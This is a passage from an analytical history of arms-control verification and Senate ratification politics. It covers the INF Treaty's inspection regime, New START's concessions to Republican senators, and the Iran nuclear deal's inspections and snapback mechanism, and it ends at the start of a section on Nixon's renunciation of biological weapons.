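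An official who dislikes a treaty can use a demand for inspection to stop it. The demand sounds reasonable to the public, and the official gives up nothing as long as the other side refuses. The refusal then looks like evidence that the rival plans to cheat, and the official never has to argue against arms control. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) says that "substantial elements" of the Reagan administration clearly wanted no agreement that they could obtain. That doesn't prove they designed the inspection plan to fail. Others in the government wanted strong checks for their own sake, and some may have seen the plan as an opening bid.

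The tactic fails if the rival agrees. To the Americans' surprise, the Soviets accepted inspection at "any time and place". Declassified records in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show that when George Shultz, the US secretary of state, raised verification in Moscow in April 1987, Gorbachev offered a more comprehensive regime than Washington was ready for.

American agencies now had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, said in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that his team would imagine a way to cheat, design a check to stop it and then think of another way to cheat. Because inspection rights were mutual, each new check also opened more American sites to the Soviets. A White House official called this the "Fruit Loops problem", because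 the proposals would by then have let the Soviets demand entry to a breakfast cereal factory. By August, Carlucci said, the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American plants was dividing the intelligence community, and parts of it wanted exemptions.

Later that month Washington cut back its plan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported that the new version allowed far fewer surprise inspections and no longer stationed inspectors at factories. Officials explained that Gorbachev had just agreed to eliminate the missiles, whereas the earlier plan let each side keep 100 warheads. The argument was sound, because under a total ban any missile found would be a violation. But other officials said that the cuts also removed opportunities for Soviet spying, and Weinberger publicly expressed a fear of such spying. European governments had doubts too, because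 Soviet inspectors would visit American bases on their territory.

The two countries had partly swapped positions on verification. A State Department spokeswoman had to deny that the United States had softened its position, while a Soviet spokesman quoted by Time welcomed the change. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact to 'Tilt' to Stiff Verification* reported that in the last weeks of the talks the Soviets were still asking for some measures more intrusive than the Americans and their allies would permit. Glitman thought the Soviets would not have carried out some of their offers and were making them for propaganda. He eventually told them that both sides should stop playing games.

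An American inspection official told the National Academies that he could send teams only to the 133 places on an agreed list, and that the final INF Treaty was "not in any fashion" an "anyplace, anytime" regime.

### How the inspections worked

The inspection regime had five parts, each depending on information from the ones before it.

1. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers, with their numbers, locations, dimensions and photographs. The United States had never seen an SS-20 before the treaty.
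2. Inspectors made baseline visits in the summer of 1988 to compare the lists with what was on the ground. The two sides recorded 7,681 items, according to a history published by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet teams carried out 31 of these inspections at 21 American sites.
3. Inspectors watched the destruction of the missiles over three years. The Americans disposed of Pershings by burning out the engines and crushing the casings. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* reported that the number of inspections during this stage would be unlimited. Further visits confirmed that bases had closed.
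4. Each side could also make a fixed number of short-notice visits to listed sites for 13 years: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in total. Each team had ten members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door*.
5. Permanent teams watched the gates of one factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

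Factory monitoring had returned to the plan because the Votkinsk plant also assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile slightly larger than the SS-20. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that inspectors had to make sure no SS-20 left the factory inside an SS-25. Glitman recalled that they could open a canister three or four times a year. To check the rest, the negotiators provided in the treaty for an X-ray machine that did not yet exist, and engineers then built it.

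Experts in sampling told Glitman that so few openings were enough. If the factory shipped 80 canisters a year and ten of them hid an SS-20 (both numbers are invented), opening four at random would have a 42 per cent chance of exposing at least one in the first year, and about an 80 per cent chance over three years. If the Soviets hid only one missile in a year, the chance would be 5 per cent. The openings alone could reveal a sustained production programme but would usually miss an isolated violation.

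The Reagan administration called its standard "effective" verification. When it presented its plan in March 1987, a State Department spokesman said the aims were to create confidence in the treaty, deter violations and detect any violation quickly enough to give warning of a threat to the allies. Paul Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the Soviets any benefit from it. Carter's officials had defined "adequate" verification in almost the same way. The INF Treaty produced far more evidence than SALT II would have, but the standard for verification had changed much less than the new word suggested.

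### The attack from the right

Reagan had said that no treaty at all was better than one "which cannot be effectively verified". His advisers knew that critics would hold him to this. In July 1987 Carlucci warned the White House chief of staff that Congress would scrutinise verification closely, because the issue was easier to understand than the technical details of weapons and appealed to people who distrusted the Soviets. It also let senators judge the administration by the standard it had applied to its predecessors. Carlucci doubted that liberal Democrats would oppose the treaty unless recognised experts such as Glenn and Sam Nunn made it respectable to do so. If Glenn took up verification again, as he had over SALT II, the White House would need a friendlier expert to counter him.

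Some members of the administration had doubts too. Weinberger warned in his memo that the administration's public image as a government that would sign only "truly verifiable treaties" did not match what it could achieve. Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had testified to only 30 to 40 per cent confidence in verification. Both men spoke before the negotiators settled the final inspection rules, but the gap they described is the difference between verification as assurance and verification as political cover.

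Some of Reagan's former officials joined the opposition. Richard Perle, who had been the Pentagon's leading arms control expert, told the White House by phone in November that a "frantic" rush to finish was producing concessions on verification. His designated successor, Frank Gaffney, resigned. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Flawed, Former Pentagon Aides Say* reported that the two men later criticised the treaty article by article. In the Senate, Jesse Helms led the opponents who distrusted any agreement with Moscow.

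The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* warned that it could be highly destabilising if the Soviets secretly improved their nuclear forces and revealed the improvement during a crisis, a worry behind much of the verification debate. Many conservatives also believed that past violations had been proven and gone unpunished, and that more inspectors would therefore only document the next one. The Reagan administration had encouraged this belief by accusing Moscow of breaking both main 1972 agreements. Some officials in Reagan's first term had gone further and treated apparent Soviet compliance as a disguise for hidden cheating. No inspection can satisfy someone who reasons this way, because they also treat finding nothing as evidence of cheating.

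In *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, Thomas Halsted, a spokesman for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Carter, replied to the charge about past violations. He called the Soviet record "quite good" apart from the Siberian radar, and quoted an American general who testified in 1985 that Moscow had complied with most of its treaties. He wrote that most disputes arose from vague treaty wording, and that a joint commission had settled most of them until Weinberger ordered the American commissioner to use it only to make accusations.

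Halsted supported the INF Treaty but believed its advocates had oversold inspection, which he said was there "for political reasons". Years of claims that earlier treaties were unverifiable had convinced the public that only inspectors could prevent cheating. He thought the Soviets had little reason to cheat, because the permitted SS-25 could reach every target the SS-20 had covered. He also feared that an inspection that found no violations would not reassure Washington, which might conclude that the Soviets had moved the evidence.

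Much of the conservative attack on the INF Treaty had little to do with verification. Henry Kissinger doubted that inspections would be reliable, but he also feared that removing the missiles would leave central Europe exposed to larger Soviet conventional forces. *National Review*, a magazine that had helped Reagan rise, put "Reagan's Suicide Pact" on its cover, and the *Washington Times* compared him to Neville Chamberlain at Munich. These critics might have opposed the treaty even if verification had been perfect.

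Senators who objected to particular details were easier to satisfy. Nunn argued that faulty wording would let the Soviets keep producing an important part of the SS-20, so the negotiators returned to Geneva, fixed the wording and won his vote. In May 1988 the two governments settled their last disputes over inspection, including which missile containers inspectors could open, according to the Los Angeles Times' *All INF Treaty Verification Snags Settled, Senate Told*. The Senate then voted on the treaty, with Reagan due in Moscow for a summit at the end of the month.

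### Why Reagan succeeded

| | SALT II | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | June 1979 | December 1987 |
| Main effect | Limited long-range launchers | Abolished a class of missiles |
| Monitoring | National technical means | National technical means and on-site inspection |
| Official standard | "Adequate" | "Effective" |
| Relations with Moscow during the Senate debate | Worsening, then Afghanistan | Improving |
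| Result | Carter asked for a delay; no vote | Senate approval, 93–5 |

Halsted thought on-site inspection was a major reason for the INF Treaty's broad public support. Carlucci expected that a treaty with weak verification would be hard to sell however well the White House campaigned for it. Nunn's vote and the settlement in May also suggest that better verification influenced some senators. But inspection could not address the complaint about conventional forces, and it worked as well as it did partly because the treaty banned the missiles completely.

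Reagan's record as a hawk is another explanation, since voters tend to believe a known sceptic who endorses a deal. Carlucci described it as conventional wisdom that the Senate would ratify any treaty Reagan signed. But many of the activists who had trusted him longest turned against him, which weakens the theory that his signature reassured the right. It may have done more to reassure Republican senators and voters who followed the details less closely. Democrats held the majority, and if all of them voted yes, the treaty needed only about a dozen Republicans. Carter also had to contend with Reagan himself, who in 1979 was among the best-known critics of arms control. The INF Treaty's opponents in 1988 had nobody of his stature.

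The INF Treaty's terms were also unusually good for the United States. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Soviet officers criticised the disproportionate cuts, according to the National Security Archive, but Gorbachev had reason to accept them, since the Pershing II could reach Soviet targets within about 15 minutes. He wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had "removed a pistol held to our head" (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The INF Treaty of 1987*, 2021). Carter, by contrast, had asked senators to accept limits that left large Soviet forces in place.

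Edward Rowny, a retired general who lobbied for the INF Treaty, recalled in an account published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that 20 to 25 senators had reservations when he began, and that the White House told him to cut the no votes to ten. Even if 25 senators had voted no, the treaty would have passed with 75 votes. The lobbying and the last concessions therefore turned a safe majority into an overwhelming one. Rowny's count is not evidence of how a treaty without inspections would have fared, because the inspections, the favourable terms and Reagan's signature were already in place by then.

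The two treaties differed in too many ways to show how much each explanation contributed. The INF Treaty's terms were probably the main reason for its wide support, since they appealed to Democrats and the military regardless of what they thought of Reagan. The inspections removed the objection that had troubled Glenn in 1979, and Reagan's reputation made it harder for conservatives to gather the 34 votes they needed to block the treaty.

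### Trust or verification

These explanations cover the American side but not why the Soviet Union let inspectors in. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) says the usual American view was that verification is a substitute for trust, so the less two states trust each other, the more checks they need. The paper argues that in this case trust had to come first. Intrusive inspection makes the host vulnerable, and in the paper's account Gorbachev accepted it because he had come to think that Reagan would not exploit the concession.

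Their account begins with the Geneva summit of November 1985. In 1986, during a conference in Stockholm, Gorbachev agreed to on-site inspections of conventional forces over the objections of the military and the KGB. The chief of the general staff accused the Soviet negotiator of "state treason". After the Reykjavik summit that October, one of Gorbachev's aides noticed that Gorbachev no longer spoke about Reagan as he had before. Gorbachev made three large concessions in 1987. In February he separated the INF talks from the dispute over American missile defence, in June he accepted inspection of missile factories and stores, and in July he agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide.

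Wheeler and his co-authors distinguish between believing that a leader means well and believing that the leader can deliver. By 1987 Gorbachev had more confidence in Reagan's intentions than in his power. Reagan's party had lost the Senate, and he was caught up in the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. If the talks had failed, Soviet hardliners could have blamed Gorbachev for making concessions and getting nothing in return, so he also needed protection at home.

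Other motives could explain the same concessions. The Soviet economy was in serious trouble, and some scholars think any Soviet leader would have had to make a deal. Wheeler and his co-authors answer that Gorbachev's main rivals for the leadership in 1985 would probably have chosen confrontation. But much of their evidence for personal trust comes from memoirs, and records from the time show less warmth. In April 1987 Gorbachev accused the administration of "extortion", and he told his colleagues that his talk with Shultz had been "good but empty". His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had recommended in a memo that February separating the INF talks on tactical grounds, because a weakened Reagan would need a major Soviet initiative before he could make any agreement.

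Trust probably made the risk easier for Gorbachev to accept, but it did not remove the need for checks. Wheeler and colleagues concede that without intrusive verification neither leader could have won over the people in his own government who still suspected the other side, so even on their account the leaders needed inspections partly as political cover.

### After the inspectors left

The right to inspect ended in 2001, after 13 years. The negotiators had chosen that period because experts expected any hidden missiles to be obsolescent by then. The ban had no end date, so from 2001 the two sides had to monitor compliance by national technical means alone.

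In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of developing a ground-launched missile forbidden by the INF Treaty. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The treaty's joint commission could discuss the matter, but neither side had the right to demand an inspection. By November 2018, about 30 meetings and other contacts had failed to settle the dispute. RUSI suggests that an early inspection might have left Russia little room for denial, and might also have given it cover to return to compliance while claiming to have misunderstood the rules.

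The old inspection rights might not have been enough, however, because they covered only listed sites and Russia could have kept a new missile elsewhere. RUSI also accepts that inspection does not help when a government has decided not to comply. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. America's allies had no inspectors' findings to consult and relied heavily on intelligence. NATO's secretary general said only that a Russian violation was the "most plausible assessment".

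## New START and the Iran nuclear deal: one president, two outcomes

President Barack Obama signed the New START treaty with Russia in April 2010 and announced a nuclear agreement with Iran in July 2015. He defended both by pointing to their inspections. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, and the treaty stayed in force until it expired in February 2026. The Iran deal survived Congress only because its opponents lacked the votes to block it. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits.

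### A year without inspectors

New START (the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. It replaced START I, a 1991 treaty that expired on 5 December 2009, before negotiators had finished the new one. American inspectors then lost the right to visit Russian missile bases, and the team that had watched the gates of the Votkinsk factory since 1988 went home. When the Senate voted on New START a year later, the United States still had no inspectors in Russia.

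Supporters of the treaty used this gap to argue for it. Rejecting the treaty in 2010 would have left the United States relying on satellites alone, which weakened the sceptics' usual argument that rejecting an arms agreement leaves the country no worse off. It also gave senators who distrusted Moscow a reason to vote yes. Even Jon Kyl, the Republican who had organised the defeat of the test ban in 1999, had warned before START I lapsed that the country would lose an important source of information about Russian forces. Opponents could still reply that the administration should have arranged a stopgap, or that inspections were not worth a bad treaty.

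Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Ten were for bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, which no satellite can do. The other eight were for sites that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage and repair facilities. Critics pointed out that START I had allowed 28 inspections. The administration answered that Russia had far fewer sites to inspect than the Soviet Union, and that one New START inspection could often cover what had taken two under START I.

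### Why a dove pays more

Republican presidents had won approval for similar treaties much more easily. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue that a dove can get an arms treaty through the Senate but has to give more in return than a hawk would, a difference they call a ratification premium. They write that Hubert Humphrey could also have gone to China if he had won in 1968, but "his ticket would have been more expensive" than Nixon's.

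Their model has a president, a senator whose vote decides the outcome, and a potential endorser, who is a senator with expert knowledge of defence. The president and the endorser know whether the rival will comply. The deciding senator does not. Each of them values a given level of military effort as follows:

Payoff = (1 − own effort) + hawkishness × own effort ÷ (own effort + rival's effort)

The first part is what remains for spending at home, and the second is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing for. Suppose both countries devote 0.25 of their resources to the military and a treaty would cut both to 0.15. With invented values of 0.64 for a dove's hawkishness and 1 for a hawk's, the payoffs are:

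| | No treaty | Both comply | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Hawk | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.225 |

Unlike the hawk, the dove does slightly better with the treaty even if the rival cheats, because it wanted to spend less on weapons anyway. The dove's signature is therefore weak evidence that the treaty is safe.

A hawkish endorser can reassure the Sena​te but may want something in return, especially if the endorser belongs to the other party and would gain from the president's defeat. Suppose the hawk in the table is a senator who values that defeat at 0.12. If the rival will comply, the treaty is worth 0.10 to this senator, so a concession worth just over 0.02 is enough to win an endorsement. If the rival will cheat, the senator loses 0.025 from the treaty and still gives up the 0.12 from the president's defeat, so the concession must be worth just over 0.145.

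This is why an endorsement can still be informative after a president has made a concession to get it. Other senators can see the concession, and a small one suggests that the expert thinks the treaty is safe. Kreps and her co-authors expect the concession to be military spending that the treaty does not cover, since an unrelated favour would make it look as if the expert endorsed the treaty only to get the favour.

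### What Obama paid

Kreps and colleagues test the argument on two pairs of treaties, each with a Republican and a Democratic president.

| Agreement | President | Checks | Main concession to sceptics | Senate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | National technical means | Trident submarine, B-1 bomber | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | National technical means | Faster growth in defence spending | No vote |
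| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Bush | START I inspections, until 2009 | Very little | 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | New inspection system | $85 billion for nuclear modernisation | 71–26 |

Nixon also worried about looking naive. He told an aide that the main point to get across to conservatives was that "the President is not being taken in." But he promised weapons his administration was, in Henry Kissinger's words, "determined to do anyway," so he gave up little by promising them.

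Senators asked more of Carter. Sam Nunn, the Democrat whose endorsement the White House most wanted, had some concerns about verification but mainly wanted a bigger defence budget. He and two colleagues asked for real growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, when Carter had requested 3. Carter resisted for months, then announced about 4 per cent on 12 December 1979, two weeks before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Dan Caldwell, a historian of the debate, believes SALT II would have passed if the Senate had voted in August. On this account, verification was a smaller obstacle to the treaty than the public argument about it suggested.

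Obama had called for a world without nuclear weapons, and Republicans held it against him as a negotiator. Senator Jeff Sessions said that someone with that philosophy would not be effective in tense talks. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia at the White House, recalled that Bush could have told legislators to trust him, but they "did not trust that Obama had made the best, smartest deal he could."

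Obama needed at least nine Republican votes if every senator voted, and Republicans treated Kyl as their negotiator. The administration contacted him at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. Kyl wanted money to modernise American nuclear weapons and the laboratories and factories that support them. Obama promised $80 billion when he submitted the treaty in May 2010. After Republicans made large gains in the November elections, he promised another $4.1 billion, bringing the ten-year total to about $85 billion, but Kyl still came out against the treaty.

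The White House left the money in place and found another endorser in Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican who was also more conservative than the deciding senator. Obama wrote to the Senate that the treaty would not limit American missile defences. Secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents published a joint article supporting the treaty, and gave the loss of inspections as one of their main reasons. Brent Scowcroft, a former Republican national security adviser, also supported it, as did Richard Lugar, whose opposition to the test ban had made it safer for other Republicans to reject that treaty. Thirteen Republicans voted yes on 22 December. The treaty passed with more votes against it than any earlier treaty with Moscow that the Senate had approved.

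The four cases fit the theory, but they do not isolate the effect of a president's reputation. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, so senators had more reason to doubt its intentions in 2010 than when they considered the Moscow Treaty. Obama thought the arsenal needed some modernisation, so only the spending beyond what he wanted counts as a concession. Kyl's refusal is also awkward for the theory, because he did more than any other senator to shape the concessions but still did not endorse the treaty. The model allows for his behaviour by including a partisan gain from defeating the president, but, as Kreps and her co-authors accept, that motive is hard to distinguish from sincere hawkishness.

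### What inspections added to the bargain

The Moscow Treaty shows how little verification may matter when senators trust the president on defence. It had no inspections of its own. The Bush administration said the inspections under START I would be enough, although they were due to end in 2009, three years before the deadline for the cuts. John Kerry, then a Democratic senator, called the agreement "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered." Democrats tried to strengthen its verification and lost by 50 votes to 45. The Senate then approved the treaty unanimously.

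New START had much stronger checks, but 26 senators voted against it. Its detailed new inspection system gave opponents more to criticise, because they could examine each rule and ask what the negotiators had conceded. Still, a dove probably gets more political benefit from inspections than a hawk does. In the model, good verification helps make a treaty safe, as do the rival's intentions.

Suppose the endorser in the example is now unsure whether the rival will comply. At even odds, the endorser requires compensation of 0.0825. If inspections raise the chance of compliance to 90 per cent, the required compensation falls to 0.0325. At complete certainty it is still 0.02, because inspections don't reduce what the other party gains by defeating the president. Inspections therefore cut the required compensation by more than half, and the president has to provide the rest in some other way.

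### "Built on verification"

The Iran deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was an agreement between Iran and six powers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others lifted sanctions. Obama announced it with a stronger version of Reagan's proverb, saying "this deal is not built on trust; it is built on verification" (White House, 2015). Iran would give up 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, reducing its stock from enough for up to ten bombs to less than enough for one.

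Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would have access at all hours to Iran's main nuclear sites. They would also monitor the supply chain, starting with the uranium mines and mills (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2015). A secret enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. If inspectors track both from the start, a government that wants a secret plant must also hide its suppliers. The day after the announcement, Obama called the system "the most comprehensive and intrusive inspection and verification regime ever negotiated."

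The main dispute over inspection concerned places that Iran had not declared as nuclear sites, especially military bases. In April 2015, while the talks were still going on, Obama's energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, had said he expected "anywhere, anytime" access. The final text was a compromise that let UN inspectors "press for visits" to military sites, as Rediff's *Iranian nuclear deal is NOT built on trust, but on verification* (2015) reported. It set a timetable:

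1. The IAEA asks to visit a suspicious place, and has 14 days to agree terms with Iran.
2. If they fail, a commission of the eight parties (the seven governments and the European Union) has seven days to decide what Iran must do. Five votes are enough, so the Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China.
3. Iran then has three days to comply.

Opponents said that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up. Moniz, a nuclear physicist, answered that traces of uranium would remain for much longer. His answer was good for a hidden enrichment plant but weaker for bomb design work done with computers or ordinary explosives and no nuclear material. The IAEA kept its arrangement for inspecting the Parchin military site confidential, as it normally does with such arrangements, and opponents in Congress called this a secret side deal.

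The Reagan administration had also backed away from a demand for unlimited access, but it did so before Reagan signed the INF Treaty. Obama's officials had to explain, after the Iran deal was reached, why it allowed less access than Moniz had led people to expect. Wendy Sherman, a senior negotiator, said "anytime, anywhere" had been popular rhetoric. By then critics were judging the inspections against that slogan, so the promise probably weakened Obama's political cover somewhat without changing what inspectors could detect.

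### Snapback as a conditional commitment

The deal included a way to bring back UN sanctions if Iran broke its promises, which diplomats called snapback. Restoring sanctions would normally require a Security Council vote, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Under snapback, any of the six powers could notify the Council of a serious violation, and sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could each veto that resolution.

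Snapback made sanctions relief conditional and addressed the fear that Iran would cheat and its friends on the Security Council would protect it. But Iran would keep any money it had earned or recovered before the sanctions returned. Snapback was also too drastic a response to a minor breach, because using it would probably end the whole agreement. An American president who threatened it over a few extra kilograms of uranium might not have been believed.

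### The votes in Congress and the American exit

Obama did not submit the deal as a treaty, which would have needed 67 votes in the Senate. Congress instead passed a law giving itself time to review the agreement and vote on it. The review lasted 60 days, and Obama promised to veto any attempt to kill the deal, according to The Peninsula's *Obama* (2015). Instead of 67 senators, he needed only 34 to sustain a veto, and with 41 he could prevent a final vote.

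On 10 September 2015 the Senate voted 58 to 42 to end debate on a resolution rejecting the Iran deal, two votes short of the 60 required. All 54 Republicans and four Democrats, including Charles Schumer, opposed the deal. The next day the House of Representatives voted 269 to 162 against approving it, with 25 Democrats among the opponents. The agreement went ahead although majorities in both chambers opposed it and no Republican in either had voted for it.

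The review law also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continued sanctions relief served American interests. From 2017, Trump had to certify an agreement he had called one of the worst ever made. He did so twice, then refused that October, saying the relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. He could refuse without showing a violation, and inspectors had not found a serious one. Twice in 2016, Iran had slightly exceeded its limit on heavy water, which is used in some reactors, and it had corrected this both times.

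In April 2018 Trump's defence secretary, James Mattis, told the Senate that the deal's verification was "pretty robust." On 8 May Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal. He complained that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites, but he also objected to the deal's expiry dates, Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups in the region. The next day the head of the IAEA repeated that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments.

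### Why inspections protected only one agreement

Inspectors can tell a government whether the other side is keeping an agreement, but their findings don't address the objection that the agreement permits too much. The limit on Iran's uranium stockpile was to last 15 years, and some limits on centrifuges were to end sooner. Iran could wait for these limits to expire and then build a large enrichment industry, and inspectors would find no violation even with perfect monitoring. The deal also did not limit Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. Reporters raised Iran's regional conduct immediately. One asked Obama at his news conference what he would do about it "quite aside from the nuclear question," as USIP's *The Final Deal* records.

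New START's critics had similar objections. The treaty had an expiry date and left out tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range type meant for battlefield use, of which Russia had about ten times as many as the United States. But Obama could offer these critics something. Money for the arsenal and a letter about missile defence made it easier for hawks to believe the United States would stay strong, even though they did not solve the problem of Russian tactical weapons. He had nothing comparable to offer critics of the Iran deal. More American warheads would not have made an Iranian missile less threatening to Israel, and the extra military aid Obama offered Israel did not persuade its government.

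Obama also had less need to make concessions to Republican senators. Kreps and colleagues predict that as the parties move apart, Democratic presidents will find the concessions needed for ratification too great and look for agreements that avoid it. The Iran deal fits that prediction. Obama could proceed with Democratic votes alone, but that left no Republican senators who had bargained over the agreement and would have to explain why they now wanted to abandon it. A bargain may not have been available, because Obama could not settle the issues of Iranian missiles and the 15-year limit with Congress.

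The endorsers are useful evidence because several of the same people judged both agreements. Scowcroft, Lugar and Colin Powell, a former secretary of state, supported both. Kissinger and George Shultz had signed the joint article for New START but publicly criticised the emerging terms with Iran in 2015. Corker opposed the Iran deal. The Republicans who still supported Obama on Iran had all left office, and they could do little to protect sitting senators from their own voters. Sceptics also had the support of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who told a joint meeting of Congress in March 2015 that the deal would pave Iran's path to the bomb.

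Iran's reputation made all this harder. It had built enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in secret and had been openly hostile to the United States since 1979. But Americans had thought just as badly of the Soviet Union when the Senate approved the INF Treaty. The form of the bargain may matter more than the other side's reputation. Under New START, both sides accepted the same limits and the same number of inspections. Under the Iran deal, Iran accepted limits and the other side gave up economic pressure, which made it easier to say that America had paid a hostile government for a temporary promise.

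Ratification as a treaty protects an agreement less than it seems to. Trump also withdrew from the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved with 93 votes. New START survived his first term partly because it didn't need renewal until February 2021, when his successor, Joe Biden, agreed with Vladimir Putin to extend it for five years. The Iran deal required Trump to sign certifications and sanctions waivers every few months. An agreement is safer under a hostile president if it stays in force without the president having to act.

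The strength of the inspections explains very little of the difference in outcomes, because the Iran deal's inspections were at least as intrusive as New START's. Obama's bargain with some Republicans explains more. It worked because New START's critics wanted things he could give them, and because he had to ask for their votes since New START was a treaty.

### How both agreements ended

Inspections under New START ran from 2011 until the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted them in 2020, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. They never resumed. In 2023 Putin formally suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, but said Russia would respect its limits. The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty by refusing inspections but, according to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, "never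 accused the Russians of failing to adhere to the limits." Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, said American intelligence could judge Russian compliance on its own.

The end of inspections still damaged the treaty politically. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. Trump said this was a "good idea" but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day he called it "a badly negotiated deal" that Russia was grossly violating, apparently referring to the halt in inspections, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026). A state that stops inspections but keeps to the limits still gives the other side's critics a violation to cite.

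The old objection about tactical weapons also returned. Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, called Russia's advantage in them an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States, the same phrase a weapons laboratory director had used against the test ban in 1999. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) also reports that Russia's foreign minister promised to respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Neither side has inspectors to check whether the other is staying within those limits.

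Trump wanted a broader agreement that included China. On 19 November 2026 he met Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Schumer, who by then led the Senate Democrats, still accused Trump of wanting to "bow down to our adversaries for a photo op," Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

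Iran kept to its nuclear limits for about a year after the American exit, then began to exceed them in stages. In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to use snapback, the deal's safeguard against Iranian cheating, but failed because nearly all the other members of the Security Council said the United States had given up that right when it left the deal.

Britain, France and Germany could still use snapback to restore UN sanctions until October 2025. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran stopped inspections there. The three European governments triggered snapback on 28 August, and the sanctions returned a month later, after only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep them lifted. The procedure worked as intended, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the result, but it did not bring Iran back into compliance. Iran had agreed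 with the IAEA in September on terms for resuming inspections, and abandoned that agreement after the sanctions returned.

By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites, and Iran had not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The Western powers accused Tehran of "stonewalling." Iran's ambassador replied that this blamed the victim of the attacks for the disruption they had caused, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The IAEA had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later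 the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

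## Restraint without verification: Nixon on biological weapons, Bush on tactical nuclear weapons

Two Republican presidents gave up whole classes of weapons without inspecting anyone, and neither suffered much political damage at home. In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and his government then backed a worldwide ban with no inspections. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush withdrew most American tactical nuclear weapons and invited Moscow to do the same, without even a treaty. If leaders could get political cover only from verification, both men should have been in political trouble, especially Nixon, because the Soviet Union violated the biological weapons ban on an enormous scale.

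### Nixon's renunciation

The American biological weapons programme was about 25 years old when Nixon took office and was becoming a political burden. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test range in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in April 1969, partly because he expected more criticism, according to the National Security Archive.

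Staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and defence committee, summarised the results that October. They thought germs were unreliable, hard to control and too slow to be a good means of retaliation. In an all-out nuclear war, germs would probably be redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". The agents also decayed, so the army had to replace them every year. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured keeping only defensive research.

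That judgement depended on the United States having nuclear weapons. Officials in the review accepted that germs could be highly effective against civilians, and that a country could acquire them before it could build a nuclear bomb. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Nixon ended the programme just when it "had finally reached fruition". Some defence specialists still think such weapons were useful. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, argues that chemical and biological weapons gave commanders an option between conventional and nuclear war. But a superpower could do without cheap weapons of mass destruction more easily than most countries, and it had good reason to discourage others from making them.

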